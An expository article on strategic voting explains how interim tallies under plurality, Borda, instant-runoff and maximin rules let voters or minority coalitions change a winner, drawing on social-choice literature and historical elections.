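# Strategic voting with a visible running tally: when a minority can change the winner, and what limits it

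## Ballots, counting rules and running tallies

Strategic voting means casting a ballot that departs from one's real order of preference to get a better result. It belongs to voting theory, the mathematical study of how groups choose among candidates. Sometimes voters can see the totals while voting is still open, as when a club elects its chair on a web page that shows a running tally. A few members might notice that the candidate they like least is narrowly ahead and that their favourite has no chance of winning. By switching their ballots to the runner-up, they could make the runner-up win.

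An interim tally is any count of votes or voting intentions that voters can see before voting closes. The leader is the candidate ahead in that tally, the challenger is the candidate the group wants to win instead, and the gap is the leader's score minus the challenger's. A ballot is sincere if it reports the voter's real order of preference, and insincere otherwise. Theorists call insincere voting "manipulation" when it gets the voter a better result, though Conitzer and Walsh concede in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that it need not be manipulative in the everyday sense. They are still concerned that well-informed voters end up with more effective ballots than badly informed ones, and that a widely liked candidate can lose merely because everyone expects that candidate to do poorly.

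### Four counting rules

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate named by the most voters wins. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic voting and nomination*, listed 47 countries that chose their national legislature or its lower house mainly by plurality, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India.

In the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, each voter ranks the candidates. Each place is worth one point less than the place above it, so with three candidates a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. The candidate with the highest total wins.

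Instant-runoff voting (IRV) also starts from rankings but counts them in rounds. In each round, the counters remove the candidate with the fewest first places and pass those ballots to the next remaining candidate on each, until one candidate wins. IRV is also called the Hare rule, the alternative vote or ranked-choice voting. Australia elects its lower house this way.

Maximin compares every pair of candidates by counting how many voters rank each above the other. A candidate's score is their lowest count against any rival, and the highest score wins. Green-Armytage's "minimax" elects the candidate whose largest opposing vote is smallest, which is the same rule as long as every voter ranks every candidate. A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival in a head-to-head comparison. Maximin always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, because that candidate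 scores above half the number of voters, while every other candidate loses to the Condorcet winner and so scores below half.

These rules can pick different winners from the same set of ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. A wins under plurality with 8 votes, although the other 13 voters all rank A last. B wins the Borda count, and C beats every rival head to head.

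### One hundred voters, counted sincerely

A single example is easier to follow if the rules agree at the start. Suppose that 100 voters are choosing among A, B and C, and that their real preferences are these:

| Number of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C |
| 32 | B > A > C |
| 15 | C > A > B |
| 13 | C > B > A |

If everyone votes sincerely, plurality gives A 40 votes, B 32 and C 28. Under the Borda count, A gets 2 points from each of the 40 voters who rank A first and 1 point from each of the 47 who rank A second, for a total of 127. B gets 64 points from first places and 53 from second places, for a total of 117. C gets 56 points, all from first places, because nobody ranks C second.

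Head to head, A beats B by 55 to 45, because the 15 voters who rank C > A > B prefer A to B. A and B each beat C by 72 to 28. These figures can be used to check the Borda totals, because a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks them above another candidate. A's total, for example, is 55 + 72 = 127.

Under IRV, C has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated. Of C's 28 ballots, 15 transfer to A and 13 to B, so A wins 55 to 45. A also wins under maximin, because its lowest pairwise support is 55 (against B), while B's lowest is 45 (against A) and C never gets more than 28.

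| Rule | A | B | C | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 32 | 28 | 8 |
| Borda count | 127 | 117 | 56 | 10 |
| IRV, last round | 55 | 45 | out | 10 |
| Maximin | 55 | 45 | 28 | 10 |

A wins under all four rules and is also the Condorcet winner. If another candidate wins under any of these rules, it is because voters changed their ballots.

Forty-five voters prefer B to A: the 32 who put B first and the 13 who rank C > B > A. The other 55 prefer A to B. Only 28 voters prefer C to A. Any group trying to replace A with one particular rival is therefore a minority, as it would be in every election whose leader is a Condorcet winner.

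### Deserting, burying and truncating

Voters can vote strategically in three ways. Deserting, also called compromising, means voting for a less-liked candidate who has a chance of winning instead of one's favourite. Burying means ranking the leader lower than one's true preference. Truncating means deliberately casting a short ballot, which leaves some candidates unranked.

The usual example of deserting is the American presidential election of 2000, in which many people whose favourite was the third-party candidate Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore, but too few to elect him. Slinko and White (2013) point out in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* that in Florida, the state that settled the election, George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Gore while 97,488 people voted for Nader.

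Green-Armytage uses a stylised version of that election to show both deserting and burying. In it, 49% of voters rank Bush > Gore > Nader, 48% rank Gore first and split equally between Bush and Nader for second place, and 3% rank Nader > Gore > Bush. Under plurality, Bush wins with 49% unless the Nader voters desert to Gore, who then wins with 51%. Under the Borda count or maximin, Gore wins if everyone votes sincerely, but Bush wins if all of his voters bury Gore by voting Bush > Nader > Gore. Bush was already at the top of their ballots, so burying helps him only by moving support from Gore to Nader, who is too far behind to win.

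The moves open to a voter depend first on the form of the ballot. A plurality ballot has room for only one name, so a voter can desert but cannot bury the leader or, short of abstaining, truncate. A ranked ballot that must be complete to be valid also permits burying, and one that lets voters stop ranking when they like permits all three moves. With three candidates, though, truncating makes a difference only when the voter names a single candidate, because a ballot that ranks B > A and leaves the last place blank still implies the whole order.

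Voters can bury a candidate under IRV, but Green-Armytage proves that they never gain by it. An IRV ballot counts for its highest-ranked surviving candidate, and the counters look at lower places only after that candidate is eliminated. A voter who ranks B first therefore cannot help B by moving A from second place to third. The Borda count and maximin use every place on every ballot from the start, so burying can work under both.

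Among the 100 voters, those who would like B to replace A have different options. The 13 who rank C > B > A can desert C for B, but they cannot bury A, whom they already place last. The 32 who rank B > A > C already vote for B, so they have nobody to desert. If their ballots rank the candidates, they can bury A beneath C, or name B alone if short ballots are valid.

### Where a visible count comes from

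Interim tallies reach voters in different ways, and the differences affect what a voter can work out from the numbers.

When members can change their ballots until voting closes, the running total already includes the ballot of the member looking at it, who must subtract it to see how the others have voted. Under plurality, switching a vote from one candidate to another also changes two totals. If one of C's 28 supporters in the example switches to B, B rises to 33, C falls to 27, and A's lead over B shrinks from 8 to 7.

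Someone who sees early results before voting has no earlier ballot to subtract, so their vote only adds to the count. But the tally is partial, and the order in which people vote can distort it. If C's supporters all vote late, the first 72 ballots show A with 40, B with 32 and C with none. Conitzer and Walsh describe the limiting case, standard in the computer science literature, where everybody but one has voted and the last voter knows every ballot. Under plurality, this voter can easily check whether a candidate can still win by adding a vote for that candidate and looking at the result.

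A poll records how people intend to vote, but they can still change their minds. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, model a poll in which every voter states a ballot, the pollster publishes some summary of the answers, and one voter then reconsiders, assuming the others will vote as they said. As with a running tally, the published figures include the voter's own answer. Reijngoud and Endriss acknowledge that the model simplifies real polling, in which pollsters question only a sample of voters.

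They also study a sequence of polls in which one voter may revise a ballot after each round. An online vote with a public count and editable ballots very nearly fits that model, except that nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. Chopra, Pacuit and Parikh had similarly concluded that opinion polls effectively act as the first *n* − 1 stages of an *n*-stage election.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

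In a 1961 paper, the philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that under any voting procedure, whatever its counting rule, a voter would sometimes gain by voting insincerely. Salles recounts in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* that they made the conjecture only in passing. Gibbard (1973) proved it in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite published another proof in 1975.

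The theorem concerns voting rules that return exactly one winner, leave nothing to chance, choose among three or more candidates, and accept any ranking from any voter. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- It is dictatorial: there is one fixed voter whose top choice always wins.
- It is imposing: there is some candidate who cannot win, whatever the ballots.
- It is manipulable.

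For a counting rule *F* and a complete set of sincere ballots *R*, *F*(*R*) is the sincere winner. The rule is manipulable if, for some *R*, a voter can get a winner he or she really prefers to *F*(*R*) by casting an insincere ballot while everyone else keeps to *R*.

Conitzer and Walsh illustrate this with three voters under plurality, where alphabetical order settles ties. One voter votes for *a*, another votes for *b*, and the third ranks *c* > *b* > *a*. If the third voter sincerely votes for *c*, the three-way tie goes to *a*, their last choice, so they do better by voting for *b*, who then wins.

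Each condition matters. With only two candidates, majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie, because an insincere vote can only help the candidate the voter likes less. Restricting the preferences that voters may hold can also prevent manipulation. Suppose the candidates stand in a line from left to right, and every voter likes candidates less the further they lie from the voter's favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, a rule that elects the median voter's favourite cannot be manipulated. Conitzer and Walsh note, however, that an organiser cannot make preferences fit this pattern, and that rejecting ballots that break it would force some voters to misreport. Adding chance to the rule helps only to a limited extent. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a rule with a random element is safe from manipulation only if it is equivalent to a lottery over very crude rules, in each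 of which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two candidates can win.

The theorem applies to plurality, the Borda count, IRV and maximin once a fixed order breaks ties. None of them has a dictator and any candidate can win under each, so all four are manipulable when there are three or more candidates.

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved only that a profitable insincere ballot exists for at least one voter and one set of ballots. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) points out that we can't infer much from this about how often voters will have such an opportunity, or how hard it is to notice. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Keller and colleagues showed that these opportunities are not so rare that they can be ignored, at least for three-candidate rules that are not close to a dictatorship or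 to a two-candidate contest. Their result assumes, unrealistically, that all rankings are equally likely.

The theorem also doesn't settle how many people have to act together. It concerns manipulation by a single voter, but in the 100-voter example no voter acting alone can change the winner under any of the four rules, even though all four are manipulable. One changed ballot can move the plurality gap by at most 2 and the Borda gap by at most 4, when the gaps are 8 and 10. It can also move the gap in the 55–45 comparison between A and B by at most 2, and C is too far behind B in first places for one ballot to change who is eliminated first under IRV. Changing this result takes coalitional manipulation, in which a group changes its ballots and gets a winner whom every member prefers.

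The theorem also does not cover what voters know. An insincere ballot may get a voter a better result without the voter being able to identify it, and Chopra, Pacuit and Parikh concluded that voters will not strategise unless they know enough about other people's preferences to see which insincere ballot to cast. In a passage that Slinko and White quote, Dummett and Farquharson thought universal sincerity plausible only if voters were wholly ignorant of one another's preferences, both before and during the vote, and they called that hypothesis "absurdly restrictive". Theorists have since studied many degrees of knowledge. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) considers a group that knows which results each of its own joint ballots could lead to, but nothing about how outsiders vote. A voter who is watching a tally knows more than that, but still lacks some information. For instance,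 plurality totals of 40 for A, 32 for B and 28 for C do not show how many of C's 28 voters prefer B to A.

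## What a tally must reveal before anyone can act on it

Reijngoud and Endriss treat a published tally as a function of the ballots, which they call a poll information function. It can return anything from every ballot with its owner's name to a blank page. For the 100-voter example, the main possibilities look like this:

| What voters see | In the 100-voter example |
|---|---|
| Every ballot | Who cast which ranking |
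| The number of ballots of each kind | 40, 32, 15 and 13 |
| The weighted majority graph | A beats B by 10; A and B each beat C by 44 |
| The majority graph | A beats B and C; B beats C |
| The scores | 40, 32 and 28 under plurality; 127, 117 and 56 under the Borda count |
| The order of finish | A, B, C |
| The winner | A |
| Nothing | A blank page |

The majority graph shows who wins each head-to-head comparison, and the weighted version adds the margins. How much a voter can learn from these depends on the counting rule. A voter who knows the margins and the number of voters can work out every Borda total. Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues (2016) point out in *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information* that under plurality, a voter can't work out the winner from the majority graph, or the graph from the winner.

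### The information set and the test for lying

A voter who sees a tally can rule out some of the ways the others may have voted. Those that remain form the voter's information set. If *b* is the full set of ballots, *b*ᵢ is voter *i*'s own ballot, and π is the poll information function, the information set contains every combination *c* of the other voters' ballots for which π(*b*ᵢ, *c*) = π(*b*).

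If one of the 13 voters who rank C > B > A sees the plurality totals of 40, 32 and 28 and knows that they include her own vote, she can infer that the other 99 voters gave A 40 votes, B 32 and C 27. If she sees only that A is winning, her information set is much larger. It includes elections in which A and B are tied and A wins on the tie-break, and one in which all 99 others voted for A.

Reijngoud and Endriss then ask whether she has an insincere ballot that would give her a better winner in at least one case in the information set and a worse winner in none. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) uses essentially the same test and calls such a ballot a dominating manipulation. A counting rule is immune to a type of tally if no voter ever has a dominating manipulation after seeing it, and susceptible otherwise.

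This test assumes a cautious voter. Someone who would accept a tiny risk of a worse result for a large chance of a better one might lie anyway. The test covers only a voter acting alone, though Reijngoud and Endriss also simulated voters who respond to one poll after another.

Publishing a more detailed tally can't make a susceptible voting rule immune. Suppose a voter has a dominating manipulation under a vague tally, meaning an insincere vote that helps in at least one case consistent with the tally and hurts in none. If a case where it helps is the true one, a more detailed tally rules out other cases but not that one, so the insincere vote still helps there and hurts in none of the remaining cases.

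In a particular election, though, more detail can remove a reason to lie. If our C > B > A voter knows only that A is winning under plurality, she has a reason to vote for B. The totals could be 49 for A, 49 for B and 2 for C, with the tie broken alphabetically, and then her vote would elect B. Once she sees that the totals are 40 for A, 32 for B and 28 for C, she knows that she can't change the winner alone.

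### How much each rule gives away

Most of the cases that matter here were settled either by Reijngoud and Endriss or by Endriss and colleagues. In the table, *m* is the number of candidates, which is at least three, and ties are broken by a fixed order.

| What voters see | Plurality | Borda count | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Immune with at least 2*m* − 2 voters | Immune with at least 2*m* − 2 voters | Immune with at least 3 voters |
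| The winner, with their own ballots counted | Susceptible with at least 4 voters | Susceptible with at least 4 voters | Susceptible |
| The majority graph | Immune with at least 10 voters | Susceptible | Susceptible if the number of voters is even |
| The scores | Susceptible | Susceptible | Susceptible |

Without a tally, an insincere vote that can change the result can also backfire. It has to help some candidate Y against a candidate X whom the voter prefers, and the other voters might be so evenly split between X and Y that her ballot decides which of them wins. For example, our C > B > A voter might vote for B when the other 99 have cast 49 votes for B, 49 for C and one for A. B then wins, whereas her sincere vote would have elected C, her favourite.

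The immunity result for no information covers every scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives fixed points for each place on the ballot. With three candidates, it needs only four voters. Conitzer and colleagues had proved it under a stricter condition on the number of voters. IRV isn't a scoring rule and doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, but the same construction works for it in all but tiny electorates, because when only X and Y are left, the ballot counts for whichever it ranks higher.

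Conitzer and colleagues also stated that every rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is immune when voters know nothing. Reijngoud and Endriss found that this can fail when the number of voters is even. Their counterexample has four voters and a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whom voter 1 ranks last. Voter 1 can gain by lying about who is last. Nobody would use such a rule, and the result does hold for maximin. If any candidates lose no head-to-head comparison, maximin selects exactly those candidates before any tie-break.

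The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem extends to any tally that lets a voter work out who would win for each ballot he or she might cast. The details such a tally hides don't affect the winner, so an insincere ballot that works in the real election also works for every set of other voters' ballots consistent with the tally. Under plurality and the Borda count, the candidates' scores provide enough information. Maximin requires the head-to-head margins, although Endriss and colleagues found another way to manipulate it using only its scores. For IRV, publishing how many voters cast each ranking is enough, since the rule treats all voters alike.

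The majority graph produces a sharper difference between rules. Suppose that our C > B > A voter learns only that A beats B and C head to head, and that B beats C. Under plurality, she may be tempted to write C off and vote for B. But the following ballots fit everything she knows:

| Number of voters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 48 | B > A > C |
| 48 | C > A > B |
| 3 | A > B > C |
| 1 (herself) | C > B > A |

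Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates, and the winner is the one who beats each of the others head to head. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, and B beats C by the same margin, so A wins. But a tally of first places shows 49 for C, 48 for B and only 3 for A. If one of A's three supporters sees that tally and moves B above A, A and B tie at 50 to 50, and her favourite no longer wins outright.

Under the Borda count, the same graph gives her a dominating manipulation. The Borda count never elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison, so she can be sure that C won't win. If she swaps her top two candidates and votes B > C > A, B gains a point, C loses one and A's total stays the same. This can't hurt her, and it helps if A and B are tied, which is possible. For example, A and B both have 102 points if 46 voters rank B > A > C, 46 rank C > A > B, five rank A > B > C, two rank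 B > C > A and she votes sincerely for C > B > A.

Maximin falls between these two. When the number of voters is even, a voter who knows only the majority graph can sometimes manipulate maximin because pairwise comparisons can be tied. Endriss and colleagues proved that maximin is immune to this manipulation when every candidate loses at least one comparison.

### Whether the count includes one's own ballot

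Results seem to conflict for the case where a voter knows only the current winner. Conitzer and colleagues write that most rules, including plurality, are then immune to strategic voting. Reijngoud and Endriss proved that, with at least three candidates and four voters, every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second is susceptible, and this includes plurality.

Both are right, because they define the current winner differently. Conitzer and colleagues mean the candidate who leads before the voter in question has voted. In Reijngoud and Endriss's model, the tally already includes that voter's sincere ballot.

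Suppose first that our C > B > A voter has not yet voted and learns that A leads among the other 99. Their votes might be 40 for A, 19 for B and 40 for C, with A ahead on the tie-break. Her vote for C would then elect C, while a vote for B would let A win. Deserting C could prevent the result she wants most, so it fails the test.

Now suppose she has already voted for C, and the tally, including her vote, still shows A winning. Her sincere ballot elects A, her least favorite candidate, in every case she considers possible, so she loses nothing by switching to B. She gains in the 49–49–2 case, so deserting C is a dominating manipulation.

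Among the 100 voters, only the 13 who rank C > B > A are in this position. The 15 who rank C > A > B also see their favourite losing, but A is their second choice. Switching to A would change nothing, because A is already winning, and switching to B might elect their last choice. The 32 who rank B > A > C also have no better option than B. With more candidates, a voter has a dominating manipulation under plurality whenever the voter ranks the winner below second place, because voting for the second choice can only help that candidate.

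Endriss and colleagues use the same idea for maximin. A voter who ranks the winner below second place swaps the top two candidates on their ballot. The swap leaves the winner's head-to-head counts unchanged, so only the voter's second choice can become the new winner.

Under the veto rule, each voter names one candidate to reject, and the candidate with the fewest rejections wins. If a voter's least-liked candidate is winning despite that voter's rejection, moving the rejection elsewhere can only help that candidate. If another candidate is winning, moving it might let the least-liked candidate win. Reijngoud and Endriss therefore found the veto rule immune to manipulation when the tally reveals only the winner, provided there are at least 2*m* − 2 voters.

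Whether the tally includes a voter's own ballot doesn't matter when the organiser publishes plurality totals, because the voter can allow for that ballot either way. It matters when a website shows only who is ahead. If people can edit their ballots, a cautious voter can vote sincerely, check whether the least-liked candidate is still ahead, and abandon their favourite only if so. Someone whose first vote is final can't check the effect of a sincere vote before committing to it.

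### Partly hidden ballots and hard computations

A voter may also know parts of other people's rankings. In the 100-voter example, a member might have heard that a colleague prefers C to A without knowing where the colleague puts B, which leaves three possible rankings. Conitzer and colleagues model such knowledge by specifying, for each ballot, the pairs of candidates whose order the manipulator knows.

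They then ask how hard it is to find out whether a dominating manipulation exists. The corresponding problem for one voter who knows all the other ballots is easy under many rules. Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple method that works for plurality, the Borda count and maximin. The voter puts the desired winner first, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining candidate who can go there without defeating the desired winner. If no remaining candidate can fill a place, no ballot will make the desired winner win.

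The problem becomes NP-hard for the Borda count and maximin when the voter's knowledge has a few gaps, even if no ballot has more than four unknown pairs. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can then solve every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the election. Conitzer and colleagues proved the Borda result by translating a known hard puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to decide, given a collection of three-member sets, whether some of them cover every item exactly once. IRV is NP-hard to manipulate even for a single voter with full information. The problem stays easy for plurality and the veto rule, with or without gaps.

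Dey, Misra and Narahari (2018), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, extended the question to groups who want a particular candidate to win. They looked for joint ballots with three levels of ambition:

- Weak manipulation succeeds for at least one way of filling the gaps.
- Opportunistic manipulation succeeds for every way of filling them that gives the group any chance.
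- Strong manipulation succeeds however one fills them.

Under the Borda count and maximin, a single manipulator can easily check for a strong manipulation, but the other two problems are hard, and all three are hard for larger groups. Under plurality, all three are easy for groups of any size.

Dey and colleagues conclude that computational difficulty remains a real obstacle to manipulation. I would put little weight on that difficulty in an ordinary vote with a handful of candidates, because of what NP-hardness measures.

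NP-hardness describes the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. With three candidates there are only six possible rankings, and one hundred complete ballots can divide among them in 96,560,646 ways, few enough for an ordinary computer to check one by one. Even for larger elections, Conitzer and colleagues cite evidence that finding a manipulation is easy on average or in many cases, and they call complexity a weak barrier when manipulators have full information. They are more hopeful about hiding information, which is up to the organiser.

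### Groups that know nothing about the outsiders

A group has more influence than a single voter, so it might need less information. *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, published in November 2026, tests this with groups that know only their own members' preferences and which candidates could still win for each joint ballot they could cast.

A joint lie is an obvious group manipulation if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it rules out a candidate who could win if the group voted sincerely, and whom every member ranks below all the candidates who could win after the lie. The second is that it makes a win possible for a candidate whom every member ranks above all those who could win if the group voted sincerely.

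Under plurality, no group with fewer than half the voters has an obvious manipulation. The other voters are a majority, so if they all vote for one candidate, that candidate wins whatever the group does. Any candidate can therefore still win after any joint ballot, and the group's best and worst possible outcomes are the same however it votes. Some groups with exactly half the voters, rounded up, do have an obvious manipulation. Suppose that 50 of 100 voters rank C > A > B and alphabetical order breaks ties. If they vote sincerely for C and the other 50 all vote for B, B wins the tie. If they all vote for A instead, A is certain to win, which rules out B, their last choice.

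This test is looser than the one for a dominating manipulation. The 50 could have elected C if the outsiders had split their votes, so by deserting C they may lose the chance to elect their favourite. The lie still counts as obvious because it improves their worst possible result.

The lower limit of half the voters applies to every rule that always elects a candidate with more than half of the first-place votes, including IRV and maximin. With at least three voters and at least three candidates, some bare majority can obviously manipulate any such rule, except possibly with exactly four voters and three candidates. In the 100-voter example, only 45 people prefer B to A. Under plurality, IRV or maximin, they have no obvious manipulation without information about the other 55 voters, which an interim tally can provide.

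### Tallies that may be wrong

The tallies considered so far have been accurate, if incomplete, but a poll may be wrong. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) models a plurality voter who has too little evidence to choose one probability distribution over the possible totals, and so considers a set of them. For each possible switch, the voter works out the lowest and highest expected gain across that set.

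Their worked example has three voters and candidates *a*, *b* and *c*, with ties broken alphabetically. The first voter will certainly choose *c*. The second leans towards *a* but might choose *b*. The third ranks *b* > *c* > *a* and is considering switching from *b* to *c*. If the second voter chooses *a*, staying with *b* produces a three-way tie that *a* wins, so switching elects *c* and counts as a gain of 1. If the second voter chooses *b*, switching makes *c* win instead of *b* and counts as a loss of 1.

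Surugue and Destercke give half the weight to "certainly *a*" and leave the other half on "*a* or *b*" without dividing it. If the open half all goes to *b*, the expected gain from deserting is ½ − ½ = 0. If it all goes to *a*, the expected gain is 1. What the voter should do depends on how he or she treats that range:

- A pessimist deserts if the lowest expected gain isn't negative and the highest is positive. Here the pessimist deserts, but only just.
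- A voter who divides the open half equally expects to gain ½, and deserts.
- A voter who puts one third of the weight on the lowest figure and two thirds on the highest gets ⅔, and deserts.

If more than half the weight were open, the lowest expected gain would be negative and the pessimist would stay with *b*. The test for a dominating manipulation is the pessimist's rule with all the weight left open, and it rules out deserting *b* because there is a possible case in which deserting hurts. The example counts every gain or loss as 1, however strongly the voter feels about the candidates. Surugue and Destercke leave it to future studies to estimate from real elections how voters distribute the weight.

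### Ballots still to come

An early count can be accurate and still be a poor predictor of the final result. Suppose the 100 ballots in the example are only the first to arrive, with A leading B by 8 under plurality, and another 400 are still to come. Suppose also that each of the 400 voters is equally likely to choose A or B, independently of the others, and that none chooses C.

Each new ballot moves the gap up or down by 1, with an average change of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances of independent ballots add, so the total change has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of √400 = 20 votes. A gap of 8 is 0.4 standard deviations. A finishes ahead about 64% of the time, B about 33%, and they tie about 4%.

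The answer depends heavily on what one assumes about the late voters. If each of them votes for A, B or C with probabilities of 40%, 32% and 28%, A's lead grows by 32 votes on average, to 40, with a standard deviation of about 17, and B overtakes A only about one time in a hundred. But a voter who sees the first 100 ballots can only estimate those probabilities. If the early ballots are a random sample, allowing for the error in that estimate raises the standard deviation to about 38 votes and B's chance to about one in seven. If early voters differ from late ones, even that figure is unreliable. Surugue and Destercke's sets of distributions suit a voter who can't decide among such assumptions.

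The uncertainty shrinks as ballots come in, but only in proportion to the square root of the number outstanding. With 100 evenly split ballots to come, the standard deviation is still 10, larger than the gap. With 16 to come, it is 4, and B has about a 1% chance of overtaking. With seven to come, B can't catch up unless people change ballots they have already cast.

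## Working out whether a plurality result can be flipped

Under plurality, the candidates' scores are all that a single strategic voter needs, as Surugue and Destercke note. A group also needs to know or guess some second choices, because its extra votes have to come from people who now vote for somebody else. With the scores and those second choices, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Subtract the challenger's votes from the leader's to find the gap.
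2. Count everyone who prefers the challenger to the leader.
3. Subtract those who already vote for the challenger. The rest are the possible deserters.
4. Compare the possible deserters with the gap. If there are more of them than the gap, the challenger can win.

In the 100-voter example, A has 40 votes and B has 32, so the gap is 8. Forty-five voters prefer B to A, and 32 of them already vote for B. The other 13 rank C > B > A. Since 13 is more than 8, B can win if they switch their votes from C to B.

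B wins if nine of the 13 switch from C to B, which raises B from 32 votes to 41 and lowers C from 28 to 19, while A stays at 40. If eight switch, A and B tie at 40, and A wins if ties are broken alphabetically. If all 13 switch, B wins with 45 votes to A's 40 and C's 15, although 55 of the 100 voters prefer A to B. These counts assume that the 15 voters who rank C > A > B stay with C. If B leads 41–40 and one of them switches to A, the result is a tie at 41, which A wins under the same tie-break.

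Each deserter closes the gap by only one vote. A switch from A to B would close it by two, but sincere A voters like A best and have no reason to help B.

B's 32 supporters can't do anything more, because each has one vote and B already has it. They can't bury A either, because A's total is the number of ballots that name A, and theirs don't.

### The general condition

Let *N* be the number of voters who prefer B to A, and let *a* and *b* be the current votes for A and B. There are *N* − *b* possible deserters, and the gap is *a* − *b*. B can win if

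*N* − *b* > *a* − *b*, which simplifies to *N* > *a*.

B can overtake A exactly when *N*, the number of people who prefer B to A, is greater than *a*, the number of votes A has. B gets at most *N* votes, when all of these people vote for B, because everyone else prefers A and won't vote for B. A keeps all *a* votes, because none of A's supporters prefers B.

B also has to beat the remaining candidates. Each of them keeps only the supporters who prefer A to B, so *N* must exceed each of those totals too. In the example, C keeps 15 votes to B's 45.

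*Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy, 2019) lists a separate inequality for each candidate that challenger B has to beat, and credits the result to Lepelley and Mbih (1987). *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) checks only the inequality against the leader, A. Both give the same answer, because if B passes A, B has passed everyone. No other candidate starts with more votes than A or gains votes when the group moves to B. The other inequalities matter only if voters outside the group also change their ballots, for instance by switching to C.

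The plurality condition is exact for an electorate of any size because the whole group can cast the same ballot, which Durand calls unison manipulation. Under some other rules that give points by rank, group members have to cast different ballots so that no rival collects too many points. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy give an example with 21 voters in which their inequalities hold but the manipulation fails, because the group's eight members can't divide their second places finely enough.

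Each losing candidate could draw votes from everyone who prefers that candidate to the winner, and one voter can belong to several of these groups. The 13 who rank C > B > A prefer both B and C to A. But only 28 voters prefer C to A, fewer than A's 40, and they all vote for C already. B is therefore the only candidate who can replace A.

B's own votes cancel out of the condition, so a challenger's place in the interim tally doesn't determine whether they can win. Suppose 40 voters put A first, 35 rank C > B > A > D and 25 rank D > B > A > C. B starts with no votes, but 60 voters prefer B to A, so B can win if 41 of them switch to B. Persuading 41 people to back a candidate with no votes is harder than persuading nine to back the runner-up.

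### When the leader is safe

A leader with more than half the votes can't be overtaken this way. If A has 51 of 100 votes, at most 49 people can prefer B to A, and B would lose 51–49 even if all of them voted for B. Exactly half the votes is also enough if A wins ties.

If A has less than half the votes, the totals alone can't show that A is safe, but they do show what share of the other candidates' supporters the challenger needs. In the example, B needs nine of C's 28 voters, or 32%. A member watching the tally might be able to judge whether a third of C's supporters prefer B to A, even without knowing anyone's full ranking.

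In *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, Myatt (2004) treats the leader's support as fixed and asks what share of the remaining voters must unite behind one challenger to beat the leader. If A has 40 of 100 votes, a challenger needs more than 40 of the other 60, or more than two thirds. B starts with 32 of those 60, or 53%.

In a contest between three parties, a party with less than a third of the votes can't finish first, and one with more than half can't lose. Myatt reports that in the 1997 British general election, the Conservatives' share of the three-party vote was between a third and a half in 270 of England's 529 constituencies. Whether they won those seats depended on how the remaining votes split between the other two parties.

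### Minority flips and split majorities

The flip in the 100-voter example replaces a candidate whom 55 voters prefer with one whom 45 prefer. In other elections, the same manoeuvre replaces the winner with a candidate whom a majority prefers. In the simplified Bush–Gore–Nader election, for instance, Nader's voters can elect Gore instead of Bush by deserting Nader.

The condition for a flip always holds when a majority prefers B to A. A's supporters are all in the minority that prefers A, so A has fewer than half the votes, while *N* is more than half. When a majority prefers A, a flip is possible only if *N* lies between A's votes and half the electorate, as in the example, where 45 lies between 40 and 50.

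Which of these situations a group is in depends on the second choices of the third candidate's supporters. Suppose the totals stay at 40, 32 and 28, but the number of C's voters who prefer B to A varies:

| C's voters who prefer B to A | All voters who prefer B to A | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 32 to 40 | It can't elect B |
| 9 to 17 | 41 to 49 | A minority can elect B |
| 18 | 50 | Half the voters can elect B |
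| 19 to 28 | 51 to 60 | A majority can elect B |

The example falls in the second row because thirteen of C's voters prefer B. The totals alone don't show which row applies, so B's supporters could sincerely believe they are rescuing a majority when they are overriding one.

The election for a New York seat in the United States Senate in 1970 shows how large the difference can be. Two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, ran against the conservative James Buckley. Goodell was the sitting senator, a Republican who had taken a liberal position on the Vietnam War. Myatt gives the result:

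| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| James Buckley | 2,288,190 | 39% |
| Richard Ottinger | 2,171,232 | 37% |
| Charles Goodell | 1,434,472 | 24% |

Buckley beat Ottinger by 116,958 votes, so Ottinger would have won if 116,959 of Goodell's supporters, about 8%, had voted for him instead. A majority of all voters preferred Ottinger to Buckley only if at least 775,716 of Goodell's supporters, or 54%, did. The vote totals aren't enough to tell how many did. Myatt reports a widespread belief that the two liberals split the liberal vote and let Buckley win. If nearly all of Goodell's supporters preferred Ottinger, then about 61% of voters preferred him to Buckley.

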